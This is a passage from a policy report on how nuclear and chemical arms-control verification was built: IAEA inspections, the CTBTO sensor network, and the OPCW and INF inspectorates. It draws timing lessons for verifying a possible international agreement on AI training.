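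North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, and inspectors kept visiting but achieved little. The agency planned to inspect seven facilities in August 1993, but North Korea offered to let the team replace only the tapes and batteries in the surveillance equipment, and the inspectors left with only part of their work done, according to the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993). When North Korea disabled the agency's seals and cameras a decade after its 1992 declaration, the agency still could not determine whether that declaration was correct and complete, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General*. The later freezes and missions that governments arranged during crises with North Korea did not settle the question.

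In South Africa the IAEA had far more cooperation and still needed about two years. Four days after the government signed its agreement, the IAEA's General Conference, which includes all member states, asked the agency to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete. Inspectors therefore had to look for anything the state may have left out of its declaration, as well as measure what it had listed to check that the declaration was correct.

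A team of senior officials began work in November 1991 and spent several months on correctness alone. According to von Baeckmann and colleagues, the team went through operating and accounting records from the years in question and analysed the type and quantity of the material. South Africa had a large nuclear industry and had already closed some of its plants, so the team depended on the authorities to open disused buildings and find old records. In 1992 the IAEA submitted a first account to its member states, the *Report on the completeness of the inventory of South Africa's nuclear installations*.

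On 24 March 1993, sixteen months into the inspections, President de Klerk announced that South Africa had secretly built a small number of nuclear weapons and later destroyed them. The agency added weapons specialists to the team, which now had to establish both that the inventory was complete and that the weapons programme had ended. A second account, the IAEA's *The Agency's Verification Activities in South Africa* (1993), followed in September. The agency had found no sign that the inventory was incomplete, but its member states still asked South Africa to continue its policy of "full transparency".

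The two cases took such different lengths of time partly because the inspectors were establishing different things. One mismatch between a sample and a record is enough to show that a declaration is wrong, but to show that it is complete, inspectors have to rule out one possible omission after another. How long that takes depends on the size of the programme, the condition of its records and how willing officials are to produce them. A clear early result from a new inspection regime is therefore more likely to show that a declaration is wrong than that it is complete.

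North Korea's programme was also small, and plutonium carries physical traces of how it was made. Chips keep no comparable trace of what they computed in a training run, so inspectors checking a declaration of past AI training would have to rely much more on logs and purchase records, as the team in South Africa relied on old operating records. A government that wanted to cheat could alter its logs and purchase records.

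### The Additional Protocol

When its inspectors reached North Korea, the IAEA knew how much it could miss at undeclared sites, because Iraq's secret weapons programme had come to light after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors who suspected such a site could ask for a special inspection, but North Korea refused one, which showed that the right to ask did little against a determined government. An IAEA booklet on safeguards names both cases as reasons for extending the checks to undeclared material.

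In 1997 the agency's board approved a remedy, the Model Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it has to report on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste stores. The report also has to cover research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit many more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and can take environmental samples, such as dust wiped from a surface, that may reveal undeclared work.

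The protocol is voluntary, however, and each state needs its own. The agency therefore had to begin again with board approvals, signatures and national ratifications, country by country. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) lists the dates for every state. The ten signatories whose names begin with A make a small but varied sample:

| State | Signed | In force | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
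| Afghanistan | 19 July 2005 | 19 July 2005 | None |
| Angola | 28 April 2010 | 28 April 2010 | None |
| Antigua and Barbuda | 15 November 2013 | 15 November 2013 | None |
| Australia | 23 September 1997 | 12 December 1997 | 80 days |
| Azerbaijan | 5 July 2000 | 29 November 2000 | 147 days |
| Austria | 22 September 1998 | 30 April 2004 | 5 years 7 months |
| Albania | 2 December 2004 | 3 November 2010 | 5 years 11 months |
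| Armenia | 29 September 1997 | 28 June 2004 | 6 years 9 months |
| Andorra | 9 January 2001 | 19 December 2011 | 10 years 11 months |
| Algeria | 16 February 2018 | Not by the end of 2024 | Over 6 years so far |

Half of these states brought the protocol into force within five months of signing, and the rest needed more than five years or have yet to do it. Austria shared its protocol with the other non-nuclear members of Euratom, so it could not bring it into force until all of them were ready. Most of the states that had no wait after signing had taken a long time to sign. Antigua and Barbuda, for example, signed 16 years after the model appeared. Algeria's delay also began before signing, as the board approved its text in 2004 but Algeria did not sign until 2018.

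By 30 June 2025, 28 years after the board approved the model Additional Protocol, 138 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol based on the model in force. Another 47 states had a safeguards agreement of some kind but no protocol in force, and nobody can compel them to adopt one. The European Union calls the two instruments together the current verification standard under the treaty, but a state can meet its legal obligations without adopting both.

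Confidence also takes time to build after the protocol enters into force. If a state has only a safeguards agreement, the IAEA can conclude only that its declared nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. Once the state also has a protocol, the agency can work towards the "broader conclusion" that all its nuclear material is in peaceful use, meaning that the agency has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. To reach that conclusion, evaluators compare the state's reports with inspection results, samples and other information, which often takes years. The IAEA first drew the broader conclusion for Morocco in 2024, 13 years after Morocco's protocol entered into force.

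For 2024, the agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 states, while 61 others with both instruments were still under evaluation. For 2025, according to the European Union's statement, the number with the conclusion was still 75 and the number under evaluation had risen to 63. Only two new protocols entered into force in the year to June 2025, so most of these 63 states had been waiting for some time.

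The long evaluations have been tolerable partly because building a bomb in secret is also slow. The IAEA estimates how long each state would take to obtain weapon material by each possible route, from diverting declared material to building a hidden plant. It calls routes of two years or less near term, those of two to five years medium term and anything longer long term, and it inspects most intensively where a route is short or the material is sensitive. The agency began to standardise this method in 2019 and had applied it to 45 states by mid-2025. Leklem and Maheshwari put the cycle of change in AI at 6 to 24 months, which would fall within the agency's shortest category.

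A state that has received the broader conclusion can lose it, because the agency reviews the evidence every year. The agency could not draw the conclusion for Ukraine in 2025 because Russia's invasion had left inspectors unable to reach some previously declared material. Inspectors found no sign of a weapons effort there, and the agency could still confirm the peaceful use of declared material. In Iran, where the government was not cooperating, the agency could not draw any conclusion that year about material previously declared at several facilities, including highly enriched uranium.

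## Building a worldwide sensor network

IAEA inspectors need a country's permission to enter it, but seismic stations can detect a nuclear test from another continent. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, relies mainly on this kind of remote monitoring for verification. Its International Monitoring System will have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries when complete. The treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and almost a tenth of the network is still missing. Even so, the stations have detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, according to the CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map*.

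The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) will formally exist only once the treaty enters into force. Until then, a Preparatory Commission in Vienna builds and runs the network under the CTBTO name.

### Twenty years of trials

Governments had discussed such a network since the 1950s. Console, a former participant in the later talks, recounts in *The GSE Story* (2025) that the British delegation proposed 160 to 170 land-based posts at a 1958 conference of experts in Geneva, but nobody built them. Experts kept meeting in Geneva until 1973, when two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a monitoring system. They wanted a standing group with a mandate from governments. The disarmament conference in Geneva created one, the Group of Scientific Experts, on 22 July 1976.

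The group had to specify a worldwide set of seismic stations, the links to carry their data and the centres to process it. In its first scheme, analysts at each station would read their own seismograms and send the arrival time and strength of each signal by telex over the World Meteorological Organization's network. Stations would send full recordings only on request, because the telex links carried just 80 bits per second.

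The experts then ran three global trials. In 1984 they exchanged summaries. In 1991 they added full recordings, sent over faster links. Up to four experimental data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the results. The third trial began in January 1995 with a single prototype centre in Arlington and plans for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary seismic stations. More than 50 countries eventually took part.

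When governments signed the treaty, the prototype had been running for 20 months. It was collecting data in real time, combining signals from different stations to locate events, and issuing reviewed bulletins every day. The trials had therefore shown that rival states would share their recordings and that one centre could process them. They had shown much less about the network's other kinds of sensor, since the prototype started with only seismic data. Console also notes that the data came mainly from natural earthquakes, and these are a poor test of whether the system could catch a government trying to hide an explosion.

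Preparation thus took just over 20 years, from the group's creation to the treaty's signing. The handover to Vienna then took more than five years. The prototype ran until February 2000, and its engineers finished transferring the software early in 2002.

### The sensors and the data centre

The network uses four kinds of sensor because explosions underground, under water and in the air leave different traces. The certified figures below, for the end of 2025, come from the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

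| Facility | Planned | Certified | What it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic station | 50 | 45 | Shock waves in the ground |
| Auxiliary seismic station | 120 | 110 | The same, as a supplement to the primary stations |
| Hydroacoustic station | 11 | 11 | Sound waves in the ocean |
| Infrasound station | 60 | 54 | Sound waves in the air, too low for people to hear |
| Radionuclide station | 80 | 73 | Radioactive particles and gases |
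| Radionuclide laboratory | 16 | 14 | Substances in samples from the radionuclide stations |
| Total | 337 | 307 | |

Eleven hydroacoustic stations are enough for all the oceans because sound travels thousands of kilometres through water with little loss. Only the radionuclide stations can show that an explosion was nuclear, since a large charge of ordinary explosive also shakes the ground. The ground traps most of the radioactive particles from an underground test, but gases such as xenon can leak out through cracks. The treaty therefore provides for xenon detectors at 40 of the 80 radionuclide stations. The CTBTO had certified 26 of the 40 by the end of 2025.

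Stations send their data over satellite and land links to the International Data Centre in Vienna, an average of 36 gigabytes a day in 2025. Computers there match signals from several stations to work out where and when something happened. Analysts check the results, and the centre sends its bulletins and the raw data to the states that have signed the treaty. When stations detect xenon, analysts also have to rule out civilian sources such as nuclear reactors, which release it all the time.

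Member states, not the centre, judge whether anyone has broken the treaty, whereas in the IAEA the secretariat assesses compliance, as Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna explain in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*. For this judgement, Norway relies on NORSAR, a seismological institute with over 50 years' experience. Governments without such a body receive the evidence but have to rely on others to interpret it. Many countries have been in this position, and since 2022 a CTBTO programme has helped 17 of them set up or revive a national data centre.

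### From a map reference to a working station

The treaty lists a location for each facility, and the commission can approve a move if the place proves unsuitable. Surveyors look for a site with access, power, communications and little background noise from sources such as traffic or surf. The CTBTO also tries to reach a facility agreement with the host government, covering construction, visits by CTBTO staff, tax and customs exemptions for equipment, station security and data transmission to Vienna.

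The CTBTO counts a station as installed once it has been built and equipped, and testing can then begin. If the station meets all the technical specifications, the CTBTO certifies it as an operational part of the network. This distinction is why official totals seem inconsistent. At the end of 2025, 301 stations were installed, and 293 of those were certified. With 14 certified laboratories, the network had 307 certified facilities.

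Stations need decades of upkeep after they are certified. In 2025, more than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support, and the CTBTO worked on 62 projects to replace or renovate ageing equipment. The CTBTO must also recheck a station's certification after any change that significantly affects its data.

A certified station can also be partly out of service for years. In 2000, the CTBTO certified a hydroacoustic station with two sets of underwater microphones off the island of Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean. In March 2014 a cable broke on the seabed 189 kilometres from shore, and the northern set sent no data until a repair ship restored it on 17 June 2026, according to the CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*. The hydroacoustic network then became the first of the four networks to be fully operational, nine years after the CTBTO certified its last station.

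Shorter interruptions are common. Each station is supposed to be online at least 98% of the time, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* (2026). In 2024 the average data availability of certified stations ranged from 97.5% for infrasound to 84.1% for auxiliary seismic stations. Host governments must pay to run the auxiliary stations, and some developing countries struggle to do so.

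The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), the source of the availability figures, also gives the costs. The commission's budgets from 1997 to 2025 total about $3.15 billion, including $139 million for 2025. Around 80% of the total went to verification. Of that, $558 million (18% of the total) was for installing and upgrading stations, and roughly $2 billion was for other work, such as operating the stations, running the data centre and preparing for on-site inspections.

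Those totals understate the cost because they leave out hosts' own spending and much of what governments donate. The United States pledged up to $25.5 million to rebuild a single hydroacoustic station in the French Southern Territories, according to the CTBTO's *Large voluntary contribution by the United States*. The official $558 million would average less than $2 million for each of the 321 stations.

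### Fast growth and a slow finish

| Date | Certified facilities, out of 337 |
|---|---|
| September 1996 (signature) | 0 |
| 2000 | First certifications |
| 2019 | 300 |
| Late 2021 | 303 |
| End of 2025 | 307 |
| October 2026 | 308 |

Ringdal and colleagues recall that the first station certified was NORSAR's seismic array in south-eastern Norway. It was already 30 years old, having been built with American money between 1968 and 1970. Other early stations existed before the treaty too. Even in Antarctica, 5 of the 13 planned stations had belonged to scientific networks and needed only upgrading, according to the CTBTO's *Building Infrasound Station 55 in Windless Blight, Antarctica*.

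*CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*, a 2019 conference presentation, marked the 300th certification. The CTBTO had certified about 16 facilities a year since 2000. It then took six years to certify the next seven. At that pace, the remaining 29 would take about 25 more years. The figure for October 2026 assumes that the CTBTO has certified only one facility this year, in Antarctica, because it has not published a newer total.

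At the end of 2025, 28 stations still lacked certification, and most of them had not been built. Eight were installed, two were under construction, the CTBTO was negotiating contracts for five, and work on the other 13 had not started. Some of these depend on politics. Pakistan, for instance, is supposed to host two stations but has never signed the treaty. The CTBTO credits political agreements and outreach for recent progress in countries where little had happened before.

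A station can take years to set up even when the host government is willing. Engineers from the University of Alaska Fairbanks spent several years designing the equipment and arranging transport for the infrasound station at Palmer Station, a US research base near the tip of the Antarctic Peninsula. Because fuel would have been hard to resupply, they chose solar panels and batteries, which limited the station to half the power that other stations use.

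In early 2026 a cargo ship delivered the equipment, and a team of ten crossed from Argentina in a 24-metre sailing vessel. They carried batteries, sensors and housings by hand over rough ground and finished the station in 20 days, nearly three decades after its coordinates were first defined, according to the CTBTO's *US nears IMS completion with Antarctic infrasound station*. Data began reaching Vienna in March, and the CTBTO certified the station on 5 October, after about seven months of testing and certification work.

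Engineers installed a remote hydroacoustic station in the Crozet Islands, in the southern Indian Ocean, in December 2016 after nearly 20 years of setbacks, InDepthNews (2017) reported. Planners who expect the last sites to take only as long as the average site will underestimate the time needed, because the easier sites were built first.

Côte d'Ivoire ratified the treaty on 11 March 2003, according to the CTBTO's *Côte d'Ivoire Ratifies Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2003), and it hosts a seismic and an infrasound station at Dimbokro. Its government did not sign a facility agreement for them until 19 March 2026, 23 years later, although both stations were already sending data to Vienna (CTBTO (2026)). The agreement should make it easier to import equipment and keep the stations running, but it does not add any working sensors.

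Such delays are common. The dates in the CTBTO's *Facility Agreements* show that 42 of the 89 host states have an agreement in force. Another nine have signed one that is not yet in force, including Sri Lanka, which signed in 2000. The other 38 have signed nothing, including the United States, which hosts more facilities than any other country and has now completed its share. A host that wants the network to work can evidently manage without an agreement, so the lack of one is weak evidence of whether a station is running.

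### Useful before it was finished

The network began detecting nuclear tests before the CTBTO had certified any part of it. Stations that later joined the certified network recorded India's and Pakistan's tests in May 1998.

North Korea's first test, on 9 October 2006, was harder to detect because it was so small. Its yield was around 0.7 kilotons (equivalent to 700 tonnes of TNT), below the minimum of about one kiloton that the network's designers had aimed to detect. Roughly 180 stations were operating, a little over half of those planned, and about 20 of them recorded the explosion. Only a quarter of the xenon detectors were in place, but two weeks later one in northern Canada picked up xenon consistent with a nuclear test in North Korea.

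By the time of the sixth test, on 3 September 2017, the network was about 90% complete, according to the Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Certifies Final Hydroacoustic Station* (2017). More than 100 stations contributed to the analysis. Several were new stations in China, close to the test site, where the network used to have a gap.

Comparing 20 stations with 100 makes the improvement look larger than it was. The 2017 explosion was, by most estimates, more than a hundred times as powerful as the 2006 one, so distant stations would have recorded it more easily even without new sensors. More equipment also did not always bring better evidence. In 2009, 61 seismic stations recorded North Korea's second test, about three times as many as in 2006, but no radionuclide station detected it. Governments could be confident that there had been an explosion, but the network had no radioactive evidence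 to confirm North Korea's claim that it was nuclear.

North Korea also made detection easier by announcing its tests and using the same test site each time. A government that wanted to hide a test could use decoupling, which means setting off a small device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock waves. Console recounts that a 1969 study by leading seismologists identified muffled explosions below one kiloton as a weak point in detection, and they are still a concern. In 2026, a US experiment used conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a decoupled nuclear test, to help detect a kind of secret testing that China is alleged to carry out (Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

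The network's record is therefore good evidence that a half-built system can catch an open or careless violator, but much weaker evidence that it can catch a careful one. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency accused Russia of very small tests on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Russia denied it, and the CTBTO said its stations had detected nothing unusual. The lack of signals could mean that there was no test, or that the test was too small to detect.

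### Nine missing ratifications

To settle such a dispute, the treaty provides for on-site inspections, in which a team would search the suspected area for evidence of a nuclear explosion. No inspection can take place until the treaty enters into force, 180 days after all 44 states named in its Annex 2 have ratified it.

The negotiators chose the 44 by a rule that covered states that had formally participated in the 1996 session of the Geneva disarmament conference and had nuclear power or research reactors, according to the IAEA's lists. The rule brought in nearly every government able to build a bomb, but it also let any one of them block the treaty, as with Open Skies.

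Thirty-five of the 44 have ratified. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. In July 2026, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, but it is not one of the 44, so the treaty is still nine ratifications short, as the Pacific Island Times reported.

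The network runs anyway because the treaty requires the verification system to be ready when the treaty enters into force. Two months after the treaty opened for signature, the signatories set up the Preparatory Commission to build and test that system. Testing a sensor network means operating it, and once it was running, sharing the data with every signatory took little extra work. Governments also have other uses for the data. By the end of 2025, 22 states had signed agreements to use it for tsunami warnings.

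This arrangement has continued to work even among states that have not ratified. The United States finished its 39 facilities this year, and Russia has completed all 32 of its stations, according to the CTBTO's *Russia's last global monitoring system station is installed, sending data*. A reluctant government can accept sensors more easily than inspectors because it can host sensors without letting foreigners search its military sites.

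A host country can also stop sending data. On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a Russian naval test range at Nyonoksa killed several people and released radioactivity. Three seismic stations and one infrasound station in the network recorded the explosion. On 10 August, two Russian radionuclide stations near the site stopped transmitting, and two more in Siberia stopped on 13 August. Russian operators blamed technical failures, and transmissions later resumed. The other signatories could ask Russia for an explanation, but they had no right to send an inspection team.

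## Recruiting and training inspectors

Remote sensors cannot show what is inside a chemical shell or a missile canister, so governments usually have to send inspectors, who must first be recruited, trained and equipped. Two agreements from the end of the Cold War began with no inspectorate. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons worldwide, needed a new international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and each government created its own agency to inspect the other. The first INF inspections began 206 days after signature, while the OPCW's first inspection came after 1,603 days.

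### The delay written into the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993. According to *Article XXI Entry into Force* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, it would enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature. The two-year minimum guaranteed some time to build an inspectorate even if governments ratified quickly, but they ratified too slowly for it to have any effect. Hungary deposited the 65th ratification on 31 October 1996, according to the OPCW, and the convention entered into force on 29 April 1997, more than two years after the earliest date the text allowed.

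The 180 days mattered more, because the signatories had tied their spending to the 65th ratification. A Preparatory Commission divided its work into two phases. In the first, a secretariat of up to 123 people supported the negotiations over procedures and bought equipment. The second phase, with its own budget and 106 more posts, could begin only after the 65th ratification. Governments thus avoided paying for a full organisation before they knew when inspections would start, but the secretariat had only about six months to train recruits as inspectors.

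### What the Preparatory Commission finished

The signatories created the commission on the day the convention opened for signature, and it first met in The Hague four weeks later. By April 1997 it had 162 member states and had held 16 sessions, according to the OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Final Report* (1997). Its expert groups wrote safety rules, guidelines for inspecting weapons stores and destruction plants, and a procedure for host countries to examine the inspectors' equipment at the border.

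Equipment took up much of their time. The experts had to agree on what each instrument should do and then on its technical specification, and several governments tested the major items. One was a portable neutron device that can detect elements such as phosphorus and chlorine in a sealed container without inspectors having to open it. By April 1997 the commission had bought about 15,000 items. Trainees were using three-quarters of them, and the rest were stored in Rijswijk, near The Hague, in the same building as a new laboratory. Finland provided a database system for identifying chemicals, and the commission began testing national laboratories that might analyse samples for the OPCW.

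In early January 1997, 148 trainees began a 20-week course. Some member states lent factories where the trainees practised checking how much of a chemical went into a process, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Head of Chemical Weapons Verification Body* (1997). The course ended with trial inspections in seven countries, including China, Germany and Japan.

According to the OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998), 135 trainees completed the course. The OPCW hired 111 of them when the convention entered into force. The other 24 came from countries that had not yet ratified, and only 14 of those joined during the rest of 1997. Slow ratification therefore delayed the convention's entry into force and left the inspectorate without some of the people trained for it.

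A 20-week course that starts in early January ends in late May, about a month after entry into force. Starting it earlier would have saved little time. Members had until 29 May to submit their declarations, so inspectors who finished in March would have had few declared sites to visit.

The commission made every decision by consensus, so any member could block one. Its final report lists more than thirty unresolved issues. The commission had not settled the full procedures for inspecting former weapons factories or for investigating an alleged chemical attack. It also had no agreed list of approved equipment, though it had bought 15,000 items. Another unresolved issue concerned plants that process castor beans, which contain the poison ricin.

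The convention's members settled many of these issues, including the equipment list, at their first conference in May 1997. But at the end of the year they still had not agreed on how to judge whether chemical weapons made between 1925 and 1946 were usable, or on who should pay for some inspections.

### The OPCW's first seven months

The first inspection began on 4 June 1997 at an American plant that was already destroying chemical weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1997). By the end of the year the OPCW had completed 125 inspections at 107 sites in 22 countries. It inspected all 34 declared weapons production facilities within the convention's 120-day limit and finished its first visits to declared weapons stores on 11 November.

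The inspectors had little time to spare. They averaged 68 days on site in seven months, a rate of 117 days a year, just under the 120 that the OPCW's health and safety staff recommended. They spent about 61% of all inspector days watching weapons being destroyed in the United States, because the convention gives inspectors access throughout the process and the existing plants were hard to monitor without people there.

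Declarations were a bigger problem than staffing. Of the 87 states that owed one by 29 May, 31 submitted it on time. By the end of the year, 73 of the 105 members had submitted one, and many of the declarations were incomplete. The OPCW had planned to process them electronically, but its document system had not passed a security review, so staff photocopied and sorted confidential papers by hand.

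The early inspections were also less thorough than the OPCW had intended. In 1997 inspectors brought no analytical equipment. When they needed a sample analysed, they used the host country's instruments, and sometimes the host's staff did the analysis while the inspectors watched. The OPCW was still modifying its main instrument, a gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer, which separates a mixture and identifies the chemicals in it. Members wanted a version that recognised chemicals relevant to the treaty without revealing a company's other secrets. The instrument's reference library covered less than a tenth of the relevant compounds. Hosts also restricted the use of approved equipment during 37 of the inspections.

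These inspections could still establish a good deal. For example, a team can see that a factory is derelict without using a spectrometer. But the inspections justified less confidence than you would expect from the number of visits. The OPCW reported that its teams could not confirm the quantity and identity of the declared chemicals at some weapons stores.

Late payments by members slowed the expansion of the inspectorate. The OPCW put off hiring and buying equipment until the money came, and then had too few administrators to spend it. It ended the year with 36 million of its 89 million guilders unspent. Another group of trainees was due to bring the number of inspectors above 200 in 1998.

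### Waiting for American law

The convention also covers the civilian chemical industry, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. The US government could open its own weapons depots to inspectors, and it sent the OPCW an extensive report on 29 May 1997, within the deadline, according to the Arms Control Association. But it needed a national law and then detailed regulations before it could make private companies declare their activities and admit inspectors.

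President Clinton did not sign the law until October 1998. An executive order in June 1999 told agencies to write the regulations, and the Commerce Department issued its rules on 30 December, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation*. The government submitted its first industry declarations in March 2000 and hosted the first industry inspection in May, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006). That inspection came three years after the convention entered into force and more than seven years after it opened for signature.

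The delay affected other countries too. The OPCW moved some of the inspections it had scheduled for American companies in 1999 to other members, which resented being inspected more often than the United States. Even after the regulations appeared, the Commerce Department said it lacked the money and staff to host as many inspections as the OPCW wanted. It planned to receive only one team at a time. Each visit needed American officials to escort the team, so training more inspectors in The Hague would not have helped.

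During the first eighteen months, US officials and inspectors sometimes disagreed about how much access the convention required. They later settled these disputes, partly by giving inspectors a fuller tour of each site at the start. By February 2006 the United States had hosted 67 industry inspections. Companies reported an average cost of about $24,000, 55% less than the bureau had expected. An AI agreement would probably need similar national laws, since private companies own many of the largest data centres.

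### A power that nobody has used

Routine inspections cover sites that a member has declared. To cover other sites, the convention allows challenge inspections, in which one member can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another member's territory. The inspected country has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a request it considers abusive, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority.

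No OPCW member has ever requested a challenge inspection. Even when the OPCW sent inspectors to Syria in 2013, governments relied on other arrangements. The threat of an inspection may have deterred some cheating, but governments may also have feared that a search would find nothing and embarrass them, or that the accused country would retaliate with its own request. The lack of requests doesn't show which explanation is right.

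It is also untested whether a government determined to keep the inspectors out would let them in. The American law of 1998, available on GovInfo, allows the president to refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, an exception the convention does not contain. However well prepared the inspectors were, a challenge inspection could therefore fail because the government refused it, much as North Korea refused the IAEA's request for a special inspection.

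### Building an American agency in six months

President Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. On 15 January 1988 Reagan ordered the defense secretary to set up the On-Site Inspection Agency, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, A New Agency*, a chapter of Harahan's official history of the agency, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993). The agency had to send inspectors to Soviet sites and escort Soviet inspectors at American ones. The Soviet Union gave the equivalent work to a new Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in its defense ministry.

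The American agency recruited mainly from within the armed forces. Its officers had served as military attachés, regional specialists or weapons specialists, and non-commissioned officers worked as translators, according to Harahan's encyclopedia entry, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Many staff came from the US Military Liaison Mission, as a former member of the agency recalls in Truthdig's *Arms Control, With a Heart*. Officers of that mission had spent years observing Soviet forces in East Germany. These recruits already knew the Russian language or Soviet weapons, and often both, so their training could concentrate on the treaty.

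The agency chose and trained its escort teams in the spring of 1988 and held practice inspections at American bases in the United States and Europe. Tamara Suwalow McKenna, a Coast Guard lieutenant who worked as a linguist, took part in two of these exercises. According to the Federation of American Scientists, she told the agency's historian that she was still worried about coming across terms she did not know. She later took part in 34 inspections in two years.

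The Senate approved the treaty in late May. The agency's director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, said that week that his teams were ready, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance*. Reagan and Gorbachev exchanged the instruments of ratification in Moscow on 1 June, which brought the treaty into force. Each government then had to give the other lists of up to 200 inspectors, 200 monitors for missile factories and 200 aircrew.

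The waiting period was only 30 days. On 1 July the first American inspectors flew from Frankfurt to Moscow, and Soviet teams set out the same day, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First American Inspections*. They left 206 days after signature and 168 days after Reagan's order.

In the 60-day baseline round, ten-person American teams could visit 130 Soviet sites, some of them in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Soviet teams could visit 31 American sites in the United States and Western Europe. The inspectors carried tape measures, scales and cameras. They counted missiles and launchers and compared the totals with the other side's data, but they could not rule out missiles hidden elsewhere.

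### Monitors at the factory gates

The treaty also allowed each side to station monitors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants. American monitors lived beside the plant at Votkinsk, in Russia's Ural region, and Soviet monitors beside one at Magna, Utah. Votkinsk had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still making the SS-25, a longer-range missile it allowed. The two missiles were similar enough that Americans worried that an SS-20 could leave the factory inside the slightly larger SS-25, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*.

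Monitors at the gate could measure a missile canister from outside but needed an imaging machine to check its contents, so the United States developed a large X-ray system called CargoScan. The governments did not sign detailed procedures for it until December 1989, two years after the treaty, and the system was not ready for use until early 1990.

In March 1990 Soviet officials objected to how the Americans planned to operate CargoScan, an X-ray scanner, and several missiles left Votkinsk without being scanned. The United States protested, and the two sides settled the procedures later that spring. The monitors had been at the gate since July 1988, so they had worked for well over a year and a half without equipment the Americans considered necessary. Something similar could happen under an AI agreement if inspectors reached a data centre before engineers had agreed on how to examine its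 chips.

### Why the INF Treaty was faster

| Step | INF Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | 8 December 1987 | 13 January 1993 |
| Last ratification needed | 1 June 1988 (day 176) | 31 October 1996 (day 1,387) |
| Entry into force | 1 June 1988 (day 176) | 29 April 1997 (day 1,567) |
| First inspection | 1 July 1988 (day 206) | 4 June 1997 (day 1,603) |
| End of first round at declared weapons sites | 29 August 1988 (day 265) | 11 November 1997 (day 1,763) |

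The number of parties explains most of the difference. The INF Treaty needed two ratifications, and both leaders wanted them finished in time for a summit. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65, which took 1,387 of the 1,603 days between signing and the first inspections. The OPCW began inspecting 216 days after the 65th ratification, only ten days more than the whole INF process took.

That comparison is too favorable to the OPCW, because the Preparatory Commission had already spent almost four years on procedures and equipment, while the On-Site Inspection Agency did not exist when the treaty was signed. The agency could move quickly because the Pentagon could reassign serving officers, who were already on the payroll and used to following orders at short notice. The Preparatory Commission had to recruit specialists internationally, and the OPCW then had to obtain 397 visas for its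 staff in 1997 alone.

The inspectors' tasks were also very different. Missiles are large, have a known shape and have no civilian use, so inspectors often only need to count them. A chemical inspector may have to decide whether a company is using an ordinary ingredient for a permitted purpose, without learning the company's trade secrets. Inspectors for an AI agreement would face a similar difficulty, since the same chips can run both permitted and prohibited work.

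Finally, the INF inspectors knew where they would be going, because the two governments had signed a memorandum listing their missiles and sites along with the treaty. The governments updated the figures after the treaty entered into force. The On-Site Inspection Agency could therefore plan its visits from its first day. The OPCW had to wait for declarations until after the convention entered into force, and a month later most of its members still hadn't sent one.

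The American agency kept its staff and took on more work as governments signed new treaties. According to Harahan, it grew to 760 people between 1991 and 1994, while START I, Open Skies and the Chemical Weapons Convention were not yet in force. When START I entered into force, the United States already had experienced inspectors to send.

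## When inspectors arrived within weeks

The first INF inspectors set out 206 days after signature, which is quick for a treaty. In several crises since 1991, international inspectors have started work much sooner, once within 17 days of a political agreement. They didn't have to wait for a new treaty to enter into force, because either the state already had a legal duty to admit inspectors or the UN Security Council imposed one.

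| Case | Agreement or order | First monitoring | Days | Who inspected | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria | 14 September 2013 | 1 October 2013 | 17 | OPCW, with UN support | Chemical Weapons Convention (applied provisionally), Security Council Resolution 2118 |
| Iraq, 2002 | 8 November 2002 | 27 November 2002 | 19 | A UN commission and the IAEA | Resolution 1441 |
| North Korea | 21 October 1994 | 28 November 1994 | 38 | IAEA | Political agreement, alongside its safeguards agreement |
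| Iraq, 1991 | 3 April 1991 | Mid-May 1991 | About 42 | IAEA | Resolution 687 |
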